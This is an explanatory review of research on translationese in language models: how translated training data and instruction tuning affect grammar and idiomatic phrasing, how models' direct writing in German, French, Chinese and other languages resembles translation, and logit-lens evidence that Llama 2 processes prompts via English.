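Large language models translate less literally than these specialized systems. Kunz and colleagues translated 600 English subtitles into Swedish with OPUS-MT, a specialized system, and GPT-5, a language model from 2025. The type-token ratio was 33.0% for OPUS-MT, 34.8% for GPT-5 and 35.0% for a human translator. An annotator judged GPT-5's version as good as the human one in about 40% of cases and better in 6%. These shares don't describe ordinary text, because the annotators had picked sentences that OPUS-MT translated unidiomatically.

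Some of GPT-5's mistakes were not literal translations. For "I had an old bone to pick with you", OPUS-MT translated the English word for word, which produced a failed calque. GPT-5 used a native Swedish idiom about a horn in the side, which resembles the English "thorn in the side" but does not fit here. A Swede would say that there is a goose to pluck.

Other recent work summarized by Kunz and colleagues confirms that the traces remain detectable. Kong and Macken (2025) found that language models produce more varied translations than specialized systems do, but a classifier can still distinguish them from human-written text almost perfectly. Li and colleagues (2025) had annotators mark unnatural passages and found many rigid sentence structures and overly literal word choices. Asking a model for a natural style did not reliably reduce these problems, but having it revise its own translation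 did.

The loss of variety is also visible on a larger scale. Kunz examined web pages that Google's language model Gemma 3 had translated into English from 24 languages. In samples of equal size, the type-token ratio of the translations ranged from 2.0% for Kinyarwanda to 3.6% for Javanese, compared with 4.8% for English web text that the model had not processed. Some of this gap may come from the original pages, since the English web is far larger and covers more subjects than the web in Kinyarwanda.

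## What does a model learn from translated training text?

Some of the web text that developers use for pretraining was already translated. Developers also translate large amounts of text themselves, for pretraining and for instruction tuning. Models trained on these translations often do well on tests of knowledge and comprehension, but tend to do worse on grammar and idiomatic phrasing than models trained on native text.

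### Translated pages on the web

*A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) searched for translations in web pages that the public archive Common Crawl gathered between December 2017 and February 2020. 9.4% of the unique English sentences and 17.5% of the unique French ones had a counterpart with the same meaning in another language. These figures include originals as well as translations, so fewer than 9.4% of the English sentences are themselves translations.

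More than half of the sentences with a counterpart (57.1%) existed in at least three languages. Translations tended to be worse when a sentence existed in more languages. On an automatic quality scale, they averaged 74.5 for sentences in only two languages and 68.3 for sentences in eight or more, which suggests that machines had produced most of the larger sets of translations. Larger sets were most common in small languages. In the ten languages with the least text, a sentence with a counterpart existed in 8.6 languages on average, compared with 4.0 in the ten with the most. Thompson and colleagues conclude that machine translation makes up a large part of all web text in small languages, though they lacked the totals to calculate its share for the 36 smallest.

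Some subjects are also more common on the translated pages. Professional linguists sorted 10,000 English sentences by topic. "Conversation and opinion" accounted for 22.5% of the sentences that existed in two languages and 40.1% of those that existed in eight or more. When the researchers looked up 100 sentences from the eight-or-more group, most came from articles that took little expertise to write, such as six tips for new boat owners. They suspect that publishers write such articles in English to earn advertising money and then machine-translate them into many languages. A model that learns a small language from the web may therefore pick up the subjects of these articles along with the translated phrasing.

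Newer audits cover single languages, and their results differ widely. In *MameLoshnLM*, Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026) examined the Yiddish part of mC4, a web corpus in 101 languages. At least 29.8% of the pages appeared to be machine translations, from sites that seemed to offer automatic versions in many languages. Another 21.9% were in Hebrew, which uses the same script, and 42.2% came from known Yiddish sources. They trained their own Yiddish model mostly on digitized books instead.

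Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, used an AI model to look for systematic defects in the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a newer web corpus. The model flagged one group of sites, which made up 0.28% of the documents, as machine-translated. A native speaker who did not know where the documents came from rated only one of 14 samples from these sites as defective, about the same rate as in a random sample. The sites may not contain machine translations, or the translations may be good enough that a reader does not object to them. A much larger group of sites, with 5.32% of the documents, contained machine-generated spam, so translation may no longer be the main kind of machine-made text in such corpora.

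English corpora contain machine translations too. Slator's *Machine Translation Taints Training Data* describes a 2021 study of the English web corpus C4. More than 10% of the patents in C4 came from patent offices that require filings in a language other than English, and Google's patent site usually translates such documents by machine.

### Corpora translated on purpose

In January 2026 the AI company Hugging Face released FineTranslations, which contains more than a trillion tokens of web text in over 500 languages with English translations by Gemma 3. According to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Releases FineTranslations, a Trillion-Token Multilingual Parallel Text Dataset* (2026), the dataset is mainly meant to improve translation out of English. Developers can train a system with the machine-made English as input and the original text as output. The system then learns to write by imitating the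 original text, so flaws in the English do less harm. Hugging Face also reports that models trained only on the translated English perform about as well as models trained on FineWeb, its corpus of English web pages.

Other projects translate English text into languages that have less text available. In *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues translated about 155 million English web documents into 36 languages, producing 4.8 trillion tokens. The Maltese portion is 182 times the size of the largest comparable native corpus. They trained models with about two billion parameters on either translated or native web text and tested them in Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish. The models trained on translations needed only 28 billion tokens to match the score that the models trained on native text reached after 100 billion. After 100 billion tokens, they scored about 15%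 higher. In *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (2025), Wang and colleagues report similar success with 1.7 trillion tokens of educational web text translated from English into nine languages.

These results do not show that translated language is as good as native language. The English documents came from the top-rated part of a filtered corpus, so the two kinds of training text differed in content as well as in origin. Many of the tests were also originally in English, which may favour models trained on English content. The tests were not sensitive to translation quality either. In Swedish, models trained on the output of three translation systems scored almost the same, although human raters had clearly preferred one family of systems to the other. When Idahl and colleagues had a language model judge fluency instead, it distinguished between the systems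 but found the models trained on translations no less fluent than the model trained on native text. In Norwegian tests of idioms and local knowledge, however, models trained on native text did better.

An earlier study found that translated training text lowered models' scores more on comprehension tests than on writing tasks. In *Do Not Worry if You Do Not Have Data*, Doshi, Dabre and Bhattacharyya (2024) trained small models on English web text machine-translated into Hindi and Gujarati, and on Hindi and Gujarati text translated into English. Overall, these models scored 3.56% lower on comprehension tests than models trained on native text, and 1.51% lower on writing tasks such as composing headlines.

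They tried to repair the loss in two ways. First they trained an even smaller model on native text, used it to calculate the perplexity of each translated document, and filtered the documents by the result. Then they continued the training with a small amount of native text, equal to 10% of what the model had already seen. For models that learned English from translated Hindi, the scores were:

| Training text | Average on English comprehension tests | Judging whether sentences are acceptable |
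|---|---|---|
| Native English | 76.9 | 40.3 |
| Translated from Hindi | 71.8 | 31.1 |
| Translated from Hindi, filtered | 74.6 | 34.0 |
| Translated from Hindi, filtered, plus 10% native text | 75.8 | 35.8 |

The last column shows one of the tests included in the average, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100. The repairs recovered about four fifths of the average loss but only half of the loss in judging sentences. The final model had also trained on 10% more text than the others, which may explain part of its improvement.

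### English learned from 24 languages

Kunz examined this loss more closely in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*. Kunz trained separate English models on FineTranslations text translated from each of 24 languages, including Swedish, Czech, Tamil, Zulu and Northern Sámi. The models all had 125 million parameters and split text into tokens in the same way, so their perplexities are comparable. For each language, Kunz trained one model on 100 MB of text and another on 1 GB, except for five small languages that had less than 1 GB. For comparison, Kunz trained models of the same size on native English from FineWeb.

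One set of tests measured perplexity on native English, using news, travel guides and textbooks from Wikimedia sites as well as unseen pages from FineWeb. The other set used minimal pairs from BLiMP, a standard test of English grammar. A typical pair might be "The girls saw themselves" and "The girls saw herself". The model passes if it gives the correct sentence the lower perplexity, so guessing would score 50%.

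These are the results for native English and five of the source languages:

| Source of the English text | Grammar, 100 MB | Grammar, 1 GB | Perplexity on news, 1 GB | Perplexity on FineWeb, 1 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native English | 67.14% | 75.44% | 11.75 | 15.25 |
| Swedish | 67.67% | 74.37% | 14.21 | 20.96 |
| Tamil | 67.54% | 73.49% | 14.09 | 25.19 |
| Swahili | 66.00% | 72.77% | 13.28 | 22.62 |
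| Arabic | 65.14% | 70.89% | 13.53 | 23.53 |
| Javanese | 65.30% | 68.95% | 15.40 | 24.68 |

With 100 MB of text, the models trained on translations from Swedish, Tamil and Northern Sámi slightly outscored the native model on grammar. The differences are small enough that retraining might reverse them. Kunz also gives a lower score for the native model, 66.20%, which the models for several more languages exceed. With 1 GB, the native model outscored all the others. Its grammar score rose 8.3 points, compared with 6.7 for the Swedish model and 3.7 for the Javanese one.

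The effect of translation on grammar therefore became visible only with a larger corpus. This may be because a model trained on little text has not learned enough grammar for the effect to show. As the corpus grows, the model matches the corpus's frequencies more closely, including those that differ from native English.

The effect also varied with the kind of grammar. Even with 100 MB, most models scored between 75% and 90% on agreement, as in the pair about the girls. On pairs with words such as "themselves", the model trained on translations from Zulu scored higher than the native one, 93.1% to 91.3%. Kunz suggests that the translations may use such constructions unusually often. The hardest pairs involved questions that English does not allow, such as "What did Anna meet the man who bought?" The native model scored 43.7% on these with 100 MB, which is worse than guessing, and 56.8% with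 1 GB.

On every kind of text, the models trained on translations predicted native English less well than the native model did, but the size of the gap varied. The 1 GB model trained on translations from Swedish had a perplexity 37% higher than the native model's on FineWeb, 21% higher on news, 13% higher on textbooks and 9% higher on travel guides. The native model's training text also came from FineWeb, which probably gave it an advantage on that test. The perplexity gap also reflects content, not just style, because a Swedish web page is likely to be about Swedish people and places even after translation. Content affects the grammar test less, because the two sentences in each pair are about the same thing.

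The figures also show why developers use translations despite these losses. In all 19 languages with a full gigabyte of text, the model trained on 1 GB of translations did better on every test than the model trained on 100 MB of native text. By these measures, a developer with only 100 MB of native text would do better to train on 1 GB of translations.

Leading models are many times larger than those tested and train on far more text, and Kunz notes that they could be either more robust to these effects or more strongly affected. The translations were also all into English, which machines write better than most languages. Translated training text is more often in smaller languages, where it probably leaves stronger traces.

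### Why some source languages give better training text

Translation quality was the best predictor of how well a model predicted native English. Kunz measured how well Gemma 3 translated test sentences from each language by comparing its output with a human translation. The correlation between this score and the model's average perplexity on the news, travel guides and textbooks was −0.84 for the 100 MB models and −0.86 for the 1 GB models. It is negative because better translations went with lower perplexity, which means better prediction. A correlation of −0.86 means that the two measures share about 74% of their variance (0.86 squared).

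Doshi and colleagues had found a large difference of this kind between two languages. Their smallest English models averaged 68.6 on the comprehension tests after training on filtered translations from Hindi, and 60.5 after training on those from Gujarati. More than half of the difference came from one test, in which the models judged how similar two sentences were in meaning. The researchers suggest that the machine translation was worse for Gujarati, or that Hindi web pages were easier to translate because they often mix in English.

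A varied vocabulary helped only when there was little text. With 100 MB, models trained on corpora with a higher type-token ratio had lower perplexity (a correlation of −0.56). With 1 GB, the correlation was close to zero. The 1 GB comparison left out the five smallest languages, but the effect at 100 MB remained when they were left out there too, so the change was due to the amount of text. A larger corpus may contain enough variety even if it is more repetitive than native English.

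For grammar, translation quality made little difference. The model trained on translations from Northern Sámi had more than twice the native model's perplexity on FineWeb at 100 MB, yet it scored slightly higher on grammar. What seemed to matter at 1 GB was how similar the source language was to English. Kunz took this measure from an atlas of the world's languages, which records features of their syntax such as word order. The program represents each language as a list of numbers, and calculates

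similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a and b are the two lists. If the numbers are all 1 for "has this feature" or 0 for "does not", this is the number of shared features divided by the square root of the product of the two totals. Two languages with 20 features each, 15 of them shared, would have a similarity of 15/20, or 0.75.

The correlation between similarity to English and the grammar score was 0.06 at 100 MB and 0.61 at 1 GB. It was strongest for agreement and for sentences in which related words are far apart. Kunz concludes that developers who care most about grammar should translate from a similar language. But the 0.61 is based on only 17 languages, and it falls to 0.32 when one compares their rankings instead of their scores, so a few languages may account for much of the correlation. Swedish did best, as the theory predicts, but Tamil came second even though its syntax is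 very different from English syntax.

Kunz also tested each model on the translations from every other source language. Models tended to have lower perplexity on text from languages similar to their own source. Kunz takes this as evidence of different "dialects" of translationese, which survive both the translation and the training of a new model.

The effect is consistent but weak. The correlation between syntactic similarity and perplexity was −0.25 for the 100 MB models and −0.23 for the 1 GB models, so similarity accounts for only 5% or 6% of the variation. Some of the correlation may come from shared subjects, the same problem that affects classifiers. For instance, the sample translated from Telugu contained 45,654 names of people, compared with 24,694 in an equally large sample of native English. Most models predicted the Telugu sample poorly, but those trained on translations from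 Kannada and Tamil did better, possibly because web pages in neighbouring languages mention some of the same people.

### Idiomatic Swedish before and after instruction tuning

A model can write grammatically and still use phrases that no native speaker would. *Preferences for Idiomatic Language are Acquired Slowly — and Forgotten Quickly* (Kunz, 2026) followed how three models learned idiomatic Swedish. Two had 135 million parameters each and trained on the same 25 billion tokens of Swedish web text, but one had first trained on English. The third, with 8 billion parameters, was a version of the English-centred model Llama 3 that the organisation AI Sweden had trained further on Scandinavian text.

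Kunz tested the models with two new sets of minimal pairs. The first pairs each of 479 Swedish idioms with a version in which one word is replaced by a plausible alternative, often borrowed from English or German. Swedes compare apples and pears, for example, so the wrong version has apples and oranges. The second set, taken from a popular book about translations that sound like translations, contrasts literal translations from English with more natural Swedish, much like the pairs that Kunz and colleagues took from subtitles. For "I enjoy drawing", the literal version is *Jag njuter av att rita* and the more natural one is *Jag tycker om att rita*. The literal versions were longer on average, which could distort the comparison, so Kunz relied mainly on pairs of equal length in which one version was clearly better. That left 98 pairs for the small models and 134 for the large one.

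The models learned grammar much sooner than they learned to favour natural phrasing. Llama 3 had more than 95% of its final score on most grammar tests before its extra Scandinavian training began. It reached that level on the literal translations only after 5,325 of 18,833 training steps, and its score on idioms was still rising when training ended.

Earlier training on English helped. The small model that began with English chose the right idiom in 81.8% of pairs, compared with 63.2% for the one trained only on Swedish. The models learned idioms with no counterpart in English or German at about the same pace as the others, so they seem to have learned Swedish idioms from Swedish text. They could learn even a rare idiom if its wording was distinctive. *Inte för allt smör i Småland*, "not for all the butter in Småland", appeared only 1,269 times in the Swedish web corpus, but Llama 3 learned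 it during its extra training.

Even so, Llama 3 gave some failed calques a higher probability than the natural Swedish. For "hidden costs", it ranked *gömda kostnader* above *dolda kostnader*, although *gömma* normally means hiding a physical object.

Kunz then measured what happened when the models went through instruction tuning on examples translated from English. For the small models, Gemma translated about 457,000 conversations, with instructions to make the Swedish as natural as possible. AI Sweden had tuned the large model on a different set, translated by GPT-3.5. The share of pairs in which each model favoured the better sentence changed as follows:

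| Test | Small model, Swedish only | Small model, English first | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural or literal phrasing | 58.2% → 50.0% | 69.4% → 50.0% | 82.1% → 59.7% |
| Idioms | 63.2% → 48.5% | 81.8% → 68.4% | 94.1% → 88.9% |
| Correct choice of word | 77.2% → 72.6% | 85.6% → 80.6% | 90.2% → 87.5% |
| Swapped or missing words | 90.0% → 86.4% | 95.8% → 93.9% | 98.6% → 98.2% |

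Both small models ended up at chance level on natural phrasing. The large model fell from 110 correct pairs out of 134 to 80, while its grammar hardly changed. Much of the loss came early in the tuning, so using fewer translated examples might not prevent it.

Kunz had read 20 of the translated conversations and found little obvious translationese, but the models still lost their preference for natural phrasing. A few slightly unnatural choices in each conversation could add up over hundreds of thousands of examples.

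But the experiment does not prove that translation was the cause. The most useful test to add would probably be a comparison with a model tuned on native Swedish conversations, which Kunz did not include. Instruction sets are also full of formal, technical answers, whereas idioms are more common in speech, so tuning on native text in the same style might have weakened the idioms too. Some evidence does point to translation. Another study found that instruction tuning improved models' grammar in English, where the examples don't need to be translated. Li and colleagues (2025) also link the overly literal style of models' translations to this kind of later training.

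Kunz suggests that developers might preserve idiomatic Swedish by tuning more gently or by mixing native text into the translated examples, but did not test either method. Mixing in native text resembles the fix that Doshi and colleagues tried in pretraining.

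## Do models sound translated when they write directly in a language?

Models often sound translated when they write directly in a language, though their direct writing in German or Spanish resembles a translation less than their actual translations do. The resemblance is mostly in how often common words and constructions appear, so it is easy to miss in a single sentence. It varies between models, and the most detailed measurements come from models that newer ones have replaced.

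### An English "accent" in French and Chinese

Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?*, made an early attempt to measure how natural models sound when they are not translating. They asked six models with 7 to 12 billion parameters to describe the subjects of 3,722 popular Wikipedia articles in English, French and Chinese. They then compared the descriptions with the articles in each language.

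For vocabulary, let P be the word frequencies in the human text, Q those in the model's text, and M the average of the two. The measure is

divergence = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

where D(P‖M) is the sum of P(w) log₂(P(w)/M(w)) over all words w. The divergence is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the two texts have no words in common. Suppose there are only two words, and people use each half of the time while a model uses one of them 90% of the time. The divergence is then about 0.15, or 15%.

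| Divergence in vocabulary | English | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between two samples of human text | 23.1% | 24.3% | 25.9% |
| Between human text and the closest model | 23.3% | 28.7% | 33.3% |
| Between human text and the furthest model | 30.4% | 38.4% | 41.0% |

The human samples differ from each other partly because they cover different subjects. In English, the best model's vocabulary was about as close to human vocabulary as another human sample's was, but no model came that close in French or Chinese.

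For grammar, a program worked out which word depends on which in each sentence and counted the pieces of structure that two sentences share. The researchers then calculated

difference = average similarity among human sentences + average similarity among model sentences − 2 × average similarity between the two groups

The measure is zero when model and human writing have the same mix of structures. Every model differed clearly from human writers in all three languages, including English, so some of the difference must come from habits of machine writing and not from a foreign language.

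To look for English influence in particular, Guo and colleagues searched for patterns that were common in English and in the Chinese of Meta's model Llama 3.1, but rare in native Chinese:

| Occurrences per 40,000 sequences | Native English | Llama 3.1's Chinese | Native Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two adjectives joined by "and", as in "blue and white" | 37 | 22 | 4 |
| Pronoun, auxiliary and verb, as in "he was named" | 175 | 56 | 10 |
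| Phrases such as "at the end of" | 300 | 22 | 3 |

All three patterns already exist in Chinese, but Llama used them more often than native writers do, as Swedish translators do with the "silly thing" construction. The researchers picked these patterns as illustrations, so the counts don't show how much of Llama's Chinese grammar follows English.

Models also wrote more natural Chinese when instructed in Chinese than in English. For French, the effect of the instruction language differed from model to model.

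The researchers also tried to reduce the accent with preference training. The better examples were answers that people had written in Chinese, and the worse ones were the same answers after a model had translated them into English and back. After this training, Llama 3.1's grammatical difference from human text fell from 12.2% to 9.4% when it answered questions, but its vocabulary hardly changed. Alibaba's model Qwen2 improved on both measures. Neither model lost accuracy on a Chinese knowledge test.

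Before the training, for example, Llama's essay about a table tennis contest used a literal Chinese version of "the winner was announced", a passive that sounds too formal. After the training, it wrote that the fastest person had won. The method requires training on answers written by native speakers, and the researchers couldn't find enough of these answers to try it in French.

### Separating translation from machine style

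Text can differ from native writing without resembling a translation, and Valentini and colleagues designed their experiment to distinguish these cases. They trained a classifier for each language only on native text and human translations, so that it could not learn the quirks of a particular machine translation system. The German, Spanish and Greek classifiers learned from European Parliament speeches, both originals and translations from English, in chunks of about 2,000 tokens. The Pashto classifier learned from Wikipedia articles.

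Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B then wrote new text in each language. For most languages, they received the first sentence of a speech and continued the speech in the same style. For Pashto, they wrote the first ten sentences of an encyclopedia article with a given title. Translated instructions might have influenced the models' style, so native speakers of German and Spanish memorized the task and described it in their own words. The opening sentences may still have been translations, because the prompts were originally in English.

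The researchers added several comparisons:

- The models wrote in English, where any quirks could not come from writing in a foreign language.
- The models wrote in English and Google Translate translated the result. If the classifier was detecting translation, it should treat this text much like machine translations of human speeches. If it was detecting machine style, the two should get different results.
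- The models translated human speeches, which showed how the classifier treated their actual translations.

These are the main results for German and Spanish:

| Share of texts classified as translated | German | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, writing directly | 60.2% | 56.6% |
| Llama, writing directly | 37.6% | 34.7% |
| Gemini, translating human speeches | 100% | 99.6% |
| Llama, translating human speeches | 100% | 95.3% |

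The classifiers misclassified only about 0.2% of the human texts in these two languages, so the rates for direct writing are far above what misclassified native text would produce. Gemini's 60.2% is the share of chunks classified as translated, not the share of its phrasing that is translated in style. The classifier has to label each chunk either native or translated, so a chunk just over the line counts the same as an obvious translation. Much of the models' writing may therefore lie somewhere between native and translated style.

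The English classifier also labelled some of the models' English as translated, which suggested that machine style explained part of the result. To check this, Valentini and colleagues repeated the experiment with a cleaner collection of Parliament speeches, limited to speakers confirmed to be using their native language. The new classifier found little or no translationese in the models' English. It labelled their German as translated 18 to 26 percentage points more often, and the Spanish results were in the same direction. Machine style alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the German and Spanish results.

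The cleaner collection was smaller for German and Spanish, and its classifiers were less accurate, at 96.7% for German and 88.5% for Spanish. The German classifier recognized only 76.0% of Gemini's translations and 60.6% of Llama's, so it may also have missed translation-like features in the text that the models wrote directly.

In Greek and Pashto, the classifiers labelled less of the models' writing as translated than in German or Spanish. This is surprising because models have much less text to learn from in Greek and Pashto, although less of that text may be translated. The low rate in Greek is informative because the Greek classifier was almost perfectly accurate on human text. The Pashto result is weaker evidence because some of the "native" Pashto Wikipedia articles may have been translations, in which case the classifier would have learned to treat some features of translation as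 native.

A model's other habits can also distort the score. The classifier labelled Llama's directly written Spanish as translated more often than Spanish that Google Translate had produced from Llama's English, the opposite of what one would expect. The researchers found that Llama's texts contained unusually few articles. *El* ("the") was less than half as common in them as in texts by Gemini or people, and the classifier treats a high rate of *el* as a sign of translation. Llama's lower score in Spanish may therefore partly reflect its low use of articles.

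The rates describe Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3, which are both nearly two years old. Google and Meta have each released newer models, so the rates are not estimates for current ones.

### Why readers miss it

The classifier's weights show which word frequencies made the models' writing look translated. In German, the strongest sign of native text was frequent use of *auch* ("also"), with a weight of −0.327. German speakers often use *auch* where English has no matching word, which may be why translations from English contain less of it. *Äußerst* ("extremely") was a sign of translation, with a weight of +0.200.

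The models mostly avoided *äußerst*, but their use of *auch* was closer to that of translators. Valentini and colleagues found more generally that the models left out rare words that would suggest a translation, but used common words at the wrong rates. They suggest that preference training removes the most noticeable oddities. A reader may stop at an odd *äußerst* but is unlikely to notice that *auch* appears too rarely on a page.

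Native speakers also judged 60 single sentences in German and 60 in Spanish, without knowing where they came from. The German annotator marked none of Gemini's sentences as translated, although the classifier had given that label to 60.2% of Gemini's texts. The same annotator marked 37.5% of Llama's sentences, including some that seemed either translated or machine-written. In Spanish, the figure was 28.6% for each model. The annotators mostly cited unusual words or word combinations, and rarely mentioned how often common words appeared.

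These samples are very small. Each set of 60 included several kinds of text, so each percentage probably rests on only seven or eight sentences. Even if the annotator would mark 30% of Gemini's German sentences in the long run, there would be about a 6% chance of marking none out of eight. The annotators were also co-authors of the paper, and they judged single sentences while the classifier judged whole chunks. Even so, Guo and colleagues had a similar experience when they tried to check their measures against human judgements, as their annotators found it hard to judge naturalness from individual texts.

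### Which Swedish wording do models prefer?

Minimal pairs are another way to test models. For each of their 600 English subtitles, Kunz and colleagues paired the human Swedish translation with OPUS-MT's, and separately with GPT-5's. They tested 16 models with 270 million to 12 billion parameters. One version of the test gave the model only the Swedish. The other used a prompt that asked for a translation and included the English sentence, sometimes with the lines before it.

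The table shows how often five of the models gave the human wording a higher probability than the OPUS-MT wording:

| Model | Swedish only | With the English sentence | With the English sentence and five earlier lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters, instruction-tuned | 49.5% | 32.2% | 34.0% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 47.8% | 40.5% | 42.7% |
| AI Sweden's version of Llama 3, 8 billion | 56.7% | 43.0% | 51.3% |
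| EuroLLM, 9 billion | 49.7% | 41.3% | 45.7% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion, instruction-tuned | 58.3% | 48.7% | 57.0% |

Seven of the 16 models chose the human wording more than half of the time when they saw only the Swedish. None did when they were given the English sentence and no earlier lines. The English evidently pulled the models towards a literal version, as a source text does with a translator. The effect was strongest for sentences that the annotators had tagged as direct translations. For these, the best model of each family preferred the OPUS-MT version in 37% to 45% of cases without the English, and in 54% to 71% with the English and ten earlier lines.

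The models were better at rejecting obvious mistakes. Without the English, these three models preferred OPUS-MT versions with missing words in only 19% to 32% of cases. Nearly all the models also favoured the human version by a wider margin when they chose it.

The test uses only sentences that OPUS-MT had translated badly, and one sentence in each pair is always flawed, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary sentences. A score near 50% may also make the models look worse than they are, because some of the flawed translations are good Swedish in another context. For example, OPUS-MT translated "You take rest", said to someone exhausted, as *Ta det lugnt* ("take it easy"). A model given only this phrase cannot tell that it doesn't fit.

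Results can also depend on which pairs are used. AI Sweden's model preferred the natural wording in about four fifths of the filtered pairs that Kunz took from a book, compared with 56.7% of the subtitle pairs. Instruction tuning lowered the score of the largest Gemma model from 71.1% to 59.9% on the filtered book pairs, but raised it from 55.3% to 58.3% on the subtitle pairs.

GPT-5's translations were much harder for the models to tell from human ones. Given only the Swedish, the models chose the human version over GPT-5's in 40% to 47% of cases. With the English sentence added, they did so in only 24% to 36%. Some of these choices may be reasonable, since the annotator had judged nearly half of GPT-5's versions to be at least as good as the human ones. Larger models tended to favour GPT-5 more strongly when the English was included. They may be better at recognizing a good translation,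 or another language model's wording may be easier for them to predict.

GPT-5 made fewer errors of every kind than OPUS-MT and improved most on unnatural word choices and missing words. Its remaining errors often changed the tone of a sentence. It translated "Why don't you go get some sleep?", a caring suggestion, literally into a Swedish question that asks for a reason. In another scene, police officers tell a suspect, "We could make you look clean." Both systems wrote *Vi kan få dig att se ren ut*, which sounds as though it is about washing or drugs. Both were translating from English, so these errors do not show that GPT-5 makes the same mistakes when it writes directly in Swedish.

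### What native speakers notice in newer models

Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Kwiecień, who work for the translation company RWS, tested eight models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in *Multilingual LLM synthetic data generation study 2.0* (2026). The models wrote paragraphs and conversations in eight languages, and three professional linguists rated each text from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written it.

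GPT-5's Polish paragraphs scored 4.26, and nearly 17% of the ratings were 1 or 2. The Polish linguists said that many sentences seemed to follow the syntax of a foreign source too literally, although there was no source text. No other model showed this pattern in Polish. In French conversations, GPT-5 scored 4.87 for grammar but only 4.08 for naturalness. Linguists pointed to English words such as "deal" and "chunks", and one complained that "the translation is too literal". French raters were generally strict about naturalness, which may explain part of this gap.

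GPT-5 nevertheless came second overall in actual translation, with 4.59. Translating well evidently does not guarantee natural writing without a source text. The instructions may have contributed, since professional linguists had translated them and the list of topics from English. But all the models received translated instructions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still did well in Polish conversations, averaging 4.77 and 4.76 respectively.

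The study also included texts by human writers who worked under time limits and without an editor. Their texts averaged about 4.5 and did not come first in any language. The best models can satisfy professional readers at least as well as people writing in a hurry. These ratings don't rule out translationese in the models' writing, because readers rating single texts may miss small changes in how often common words appear.

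Native speakers of other languages have made similar complaints. In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, Chung and Freienthal (2026) had three Estonians assess 100 customer-support conversations written by six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 mini. The annotators found the conversations mostly coherent but too formal, with expressions that felt translated from English. Fluency averaged 2.1 out of 3, though the annotators agreed with one another only moderately.

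Even models built for a particular language can sound translated. *PLLuM* (2025) describes a family of models developed for Polish. Polish speakers who tested them noticed English punctuation and literally translated phrases. In some emails, the body was correct Polish, but the opening and closing copied English formulas.

Automatic ratings are a poor substitute for these readers' judgments. *MENLO* (2025), which rates how native-like models' answers are in 47 languages, found that models without special training judged this less well than people did.

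In Korean journal abstracts, by contrast, the recognizable marks of translated Korean became rarer as words associated with AI writing became more common. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (Lee, 2026) examined 398,296 abstracts published between 2018 and August 2026 and found that the AI-associated words became much more common from late 2024 onward. The verb *sisahada*, "suggest", appeared in 21.4% of the 2026 abstracts, compared with the 5.3% that earlier trends would predict. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, used many of the same words when Lee had them write abstracts.

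Vocabulary also became more varied, whereas machine translation usually makes it less varied. Counting all forms of a word as one, the average abstract contained between 87 and 88 different words in each year from 2018 to 2023 and 97.8 in 2026, although abstracts hardly grew longer. Models that drafted abstracts from scratch used an even more varied vocabulary than human authors had before.

AI writing in Korean journals thus has a recognizable style that does not look like ordinary translationese. However, researchers wrote some of the abstracts without AI and probably edited the AI's text in others. A search for recognizable marks could also miss small shifts in common words, such as the shift in German *auch*.

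## Do the traces come from the training text or from processing inside the model?

Valentini and colleagues could not tell from their texts why the models' German resembled a translation, because a German text that uses *auch* too rarely looks the same whatever the cause. There are three main possible explanations.

The traces have three possible sources. The first is imitation. If the pretraining corpus contains many translations into German, the model will write German somewhat as translators do. The second is internal processing. A model that has learned mostly from English may work out what to say in a form close to English and convert it into German only at the end. The third is later training. Instruction tuning on translated examples could teach a translated style, and preference training could strengthen it if the raters favour answers in that style.

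These causes can act together, but each of them alone would affect different models. For a model that writes German, they predict the following:

| Cause | Corpus with much English and only native German | Corpus with no English and many translations into German |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | No traces | Traces |
| Internal processing | Traces | No traces |
| Later training | Traces only after later training | Traces only after later training |

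Imitation and internal processing also differ in which language leaves traces. A model that imitates translations from Russian should show Russian patterns, whereas internal processing should produce patterns from the model's dominant language, which is usually English.

Kunz trained small English models on text translated into English. The models had seen only English, so they can't have been converting Swedish or Tamil into English internally. Yet they predicted text originally written in English less well than a model trained on such text, though part of the gap came from differences in subject matter. So imitating translated text can probably leave traces by itself. But Kunz measured the models' predictions, not their writing, and the experiment doesn't show how much imitation contributes in a large multilingual model.

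### English words in the middle layers

A language model consists of a stack of layers. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a vector, and every layer adds something to that vector:

vector after layer j = vector after layer j − 1 + what layer j computes

After the last layer, the model compares the vector with every token in its vocabulary, which gives each token t a score z(t). It then turns the scores into probabilities:

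P(t) = e^z(t) / (sum of e^z over all tokens)

The vector has the same number of entries at every layer, so researchers can apply this last step at an earlier layer and see which word the model would produce if it stopped there. This technique is called the logit lens.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, decoded the layers of Llama 2, an older Meta model whose training text was 89.7% English and only 0.13% Chinese. They used prompts with one obvious next word. One prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then gave *fleur* ("flower") and left the translation blank. The model's final output was the correct Chinese word, but its middle layers decoded as the English "flower", although the prompt contained no English.

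The largest version of Llama 2 has 80 layers. In the first 40, the decoded probabilities were spread almost evenly over the vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The English word dominated in layers 41 to 70, and the Chinese word dominated in the last ten. The pattern was weaker when the model only had to repeat a word. When it repeated a Chinese word, the probability of that word rose at the same time as that of the English one or even earlier.

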